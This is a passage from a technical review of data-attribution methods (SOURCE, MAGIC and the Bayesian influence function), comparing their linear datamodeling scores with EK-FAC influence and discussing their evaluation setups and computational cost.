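$$\frac1N\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}E_L\cdots E_{\ell+1}\,\big(I-E_\ell\big)\,\bar G_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell,\qquad E_\ell=e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar G_\ell}.$$

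The term $(I-E_\ell)\bar G_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$ is the effect that builds up during a segment, and the matrices to its left give the share that remains after later training. Later training shrinks the effect much more in directions with high curvature. After a later segment with $\eta_\ell K_\ell=10$, 90 per cent of a shift remains where the curvature is 0.01, but only 0.005 per cent where it is 1.

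SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate $\bar G_\ell$. The exponential of a large matrix is normally hard to compute, but EK-FAC provides eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so SOURCE only has to exponentiate each eigenvalue. With a single segment, its formula is close to ordinary influence with damping $1/(\eta K)$.

Bae and colleagues measured the LDS with 100 random subsets per task. Their main comparison used halves of the training data, with these numbers of retrainings:

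| Data | Model | Retrainings per subset |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Parkinsons | Fully connected | 100 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 20 |
| SST-2, QNLI, RTE (text classification) | BERT | 5 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 5 |
| RotatedMNIST, PACS (two-stage training) | Fully connected, ResNet-50 | 20 |

SOURCE used six checkpoints from each training run, usually grouped into three segments, while EK-FAC influence used only the final one. With a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC influence throughout. Averaging over ten runs improved both methods a lot, and SOURCE then had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10.

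Both methods use EK-FAC, so SOURCE's lead is mainly evidence against the influence formula and its assumption that training has converged. Both methods used the same number of training runs, but SOURCE also used information from earlier in each run. Part of its lead may come from averaging gradients and curvature over six checkpoints, which reduces noise much as a small ensemble does.

The clearest evidence comes from models that had not converged. Bae and colleagues tested FashionMNIST-N, the three-epoch setting later reused in the ASTRA tests, and a similarly corrupted version of Concrete. On both, SOURCE did best, and EK-FAC influence did worse than TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients at several checkpoints and uses no curvature matrix. EK-FAC had done better than TracIn on the fully trained models.

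Bae and colleagues also trained models in two stages on different data, for instance on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing first-stage images would change the final model. Ordinary influence functions cannot represent the order of the stages, so they pooled the data from both. In these two-stage tests and the three-epoch ones, SOURCE with one run typically scored higher than the other methods with ten.

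Another test used 100 correctly classified test examples. For each one, the researchers removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, then retrained with three random seeds. A good method should find a small set whose removal makes the model misclassify the test example. Removing the sets chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods on all four tasks tested, including CIFAR-10, where SOURCE's ensemble did not have the highest LDS.

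All methods did much worse at predicting the removal of a single training example. The effect of one example is usually tiny compared with the variation between runs, so $\nu$ is very large and even 100 retrainings may not be enough. This makes single-example removal a poor test of EK-FAC, even though the influence formula describes exactly that case.

SOURCE requires saving checkpoints during training, then fitting the EK-FAC factors and computing the training gradients at each one. With six checkpoints, this takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to about three times as much when there are three segments.

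### MAGIC: exact derivatives of one training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations in SOURCE by differentiating exactly through every training step. It starts from the gradient of the query loss at the final parameters and works backwards. At each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch, computes how much each example in the batch contributed, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions. To save memory, it keeps only about $\log T$ of the $T$ training states at a time and recomputes the rest.

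Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the initial weights and the order of the data, and test how well a method predicts how that particular model would have turned out with some of the data missing. The usual LDS test instead measures how well it predicts the average behavior of a newly trained model. With the weights and order fixed, training is deterministic, so one retraining per subset is enough and a perfect method would score 1.

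The evaluation of MAGIC, a newer attribution method, used three models: a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples by training small added matrices. The queries were 50 test images, 50 text samples and 32 questions from a multiple-choice test. With a random 1 per cent of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, while the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached only 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

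MAGIC is a first-order estimate because it uses only the first derivative with respect to the example weights. Its near-perfect scores show that the first-order approximation introduces little error when only 1 per cent of the data changes. The error is larger for larger changes, and MAGIC's LDS fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20 per cent of the data.

The low EK-FAC scores therefore aren't evidence against first-order influence in general. They must come from the curvature approximation, from the formula based on the final parameters, or from the switch to predicting a single run instead of the average model. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test an accurate inverse product, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The switch alone could lower the score considerably, because even a method that predicted the average model perfectly could do badly on a single run. EK-FAC uses the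 particular model's final weights, but not its initial weights or data order.

Ilyas and Engstrom don't state the damping they used for EK-FAC or whether they averaged it over several models, so it is unclear how well they tuned this baseline. They also note that its predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. This error doesn't affect the LDS, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much a loss will change. MAGIC's predictions were nearly right in absolute value.

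MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. EK-FAC and TRAK are reportedly 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their running time hardly grows with more queries. If these figures are right, MAGIC loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

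The method also needs a smooth training procedure, in which a small change to the example weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted their training settings. They also found that it can help to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

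### The Bayesian influence function

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse-curvature product with sampling. It adds random noise to the trained parameters while the training gradients and a penalty pull them back, and records the losses on the training examples and the queries at each step. The influence is then

$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big),$$

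taken over the sampled parameters. If $f$ is the query loss, a training example has a strongly negative score when its loss rises and falls together with that of the query.

The parameters vary little in directions where the loss curves steeply, so these directions contribute little to the covariance, just as they get little weight from an inverse Hessian. If the loss is quadratic and both quantities are linear in $\theta$, the covariance gives exactly the damped influence formula, where the damping is the strength of the penalty. Otherwise, it also includes higher-order effects. The method needs no Kronecker factors and works for any kind of layer, but its accuracy depends on how well the noisy steps sample the parameters.

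The researchers compared it with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters. For each setting, they retrained the network on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10, each containing 10 to 70 per cent of the examples under study. They used 10,000 test images as queries. Both methods used a single trained model, and EK-FAC used a damping of $10^{-8}$. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

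EK-FAC and the Bayesian method had similar LDS values. EK-FAC was slightly ahead when they scored large parts of the training set, though within the margin of error, and the Bayesian method was slightly ahead on small parts. The Bayesian method avoids EK-FAC's structural assumptions but showed no clear gain, so those assumptions may not have been the main limit in this test, although sampling errors could have cancelled the benefit.

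The LDS varied a lot between the five repetitions, but the two methods agreed closely within each one. The researchers conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the effect of individual examples. Measurements by Vary and colleagues suggest that noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern. With one retraining per subset on CIFAR-10, noise makes up a large part of every measured output, and both methods are scored against the same outputs.

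Two details of the set-up also make the scores hard to interpret. The scored model had trained for eight epochs but the retrained ones for only one, so influence functions had to predict a different kind of training run. The printed formula for the LDS computes the correlation across queries within each subset, whereas the usual LDS computes it across subsets for each query. If the code follows that formula, a method can raise its score by predicting which test images are hard, even if it can't tell which training examples matter.

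A second retraining test used Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text and on each of 100 random halves of that set, and used 256 other sequences as queries. EK-FAC had an average LDS of 0.221, compared with 0.198 for a plain dot product of gradients and 0.110 for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over settings, while the researchers report that EK-FAC worked well with the package's defaults. The tuning therefore did not favour EK-FAC.

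The small gap between EK-FAC and the dot product is weak evidence about the quality of the curvature estimate. One epoch in batches of 256 is 16 training steps, or eight for a model trained on half of the data. Curvature matters little over so few small steps, so an example's effect is roughly proportional to its gradient, apart from the optimizer's rescaling. A dot product should therefore predict that effect fairly well.

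Retraining Pythia-2.8B would have taken too much computation, so the researchers instead looked at which of 400 training sequences each method ranked highest for an answer in which an AI assistant describes its objective. They judged that both methods did poorly, because the top sequences had no obvious connection to the answer. They suggest that the model was too small or that the candidates contained nothing relevant. With so few candidates, this poor result is weak evidence against EK-FAC or influence functions.

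They also report that repeating the EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, and they suspect the randomly sampled labels caused this. Fitting on more data or drawing several labels per input would reduce that noise. But they had already fitted the factors on a million text samples, so other causes may have contributed, such as the 16-bit rounding in Kronfluence's most memory-saving mode.

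Which method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of queries. On the small ResNet, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, mainly because it has no factors to fit. For Pythia-2.8B, EK-FAC's saved factors also took up 41 gigabytes on disk. But the Bayesian method computes the loss on every training example and every query at each of its 2,000 sampling steps, so it would quickly lose its speed advantage when scoring a large corpus.
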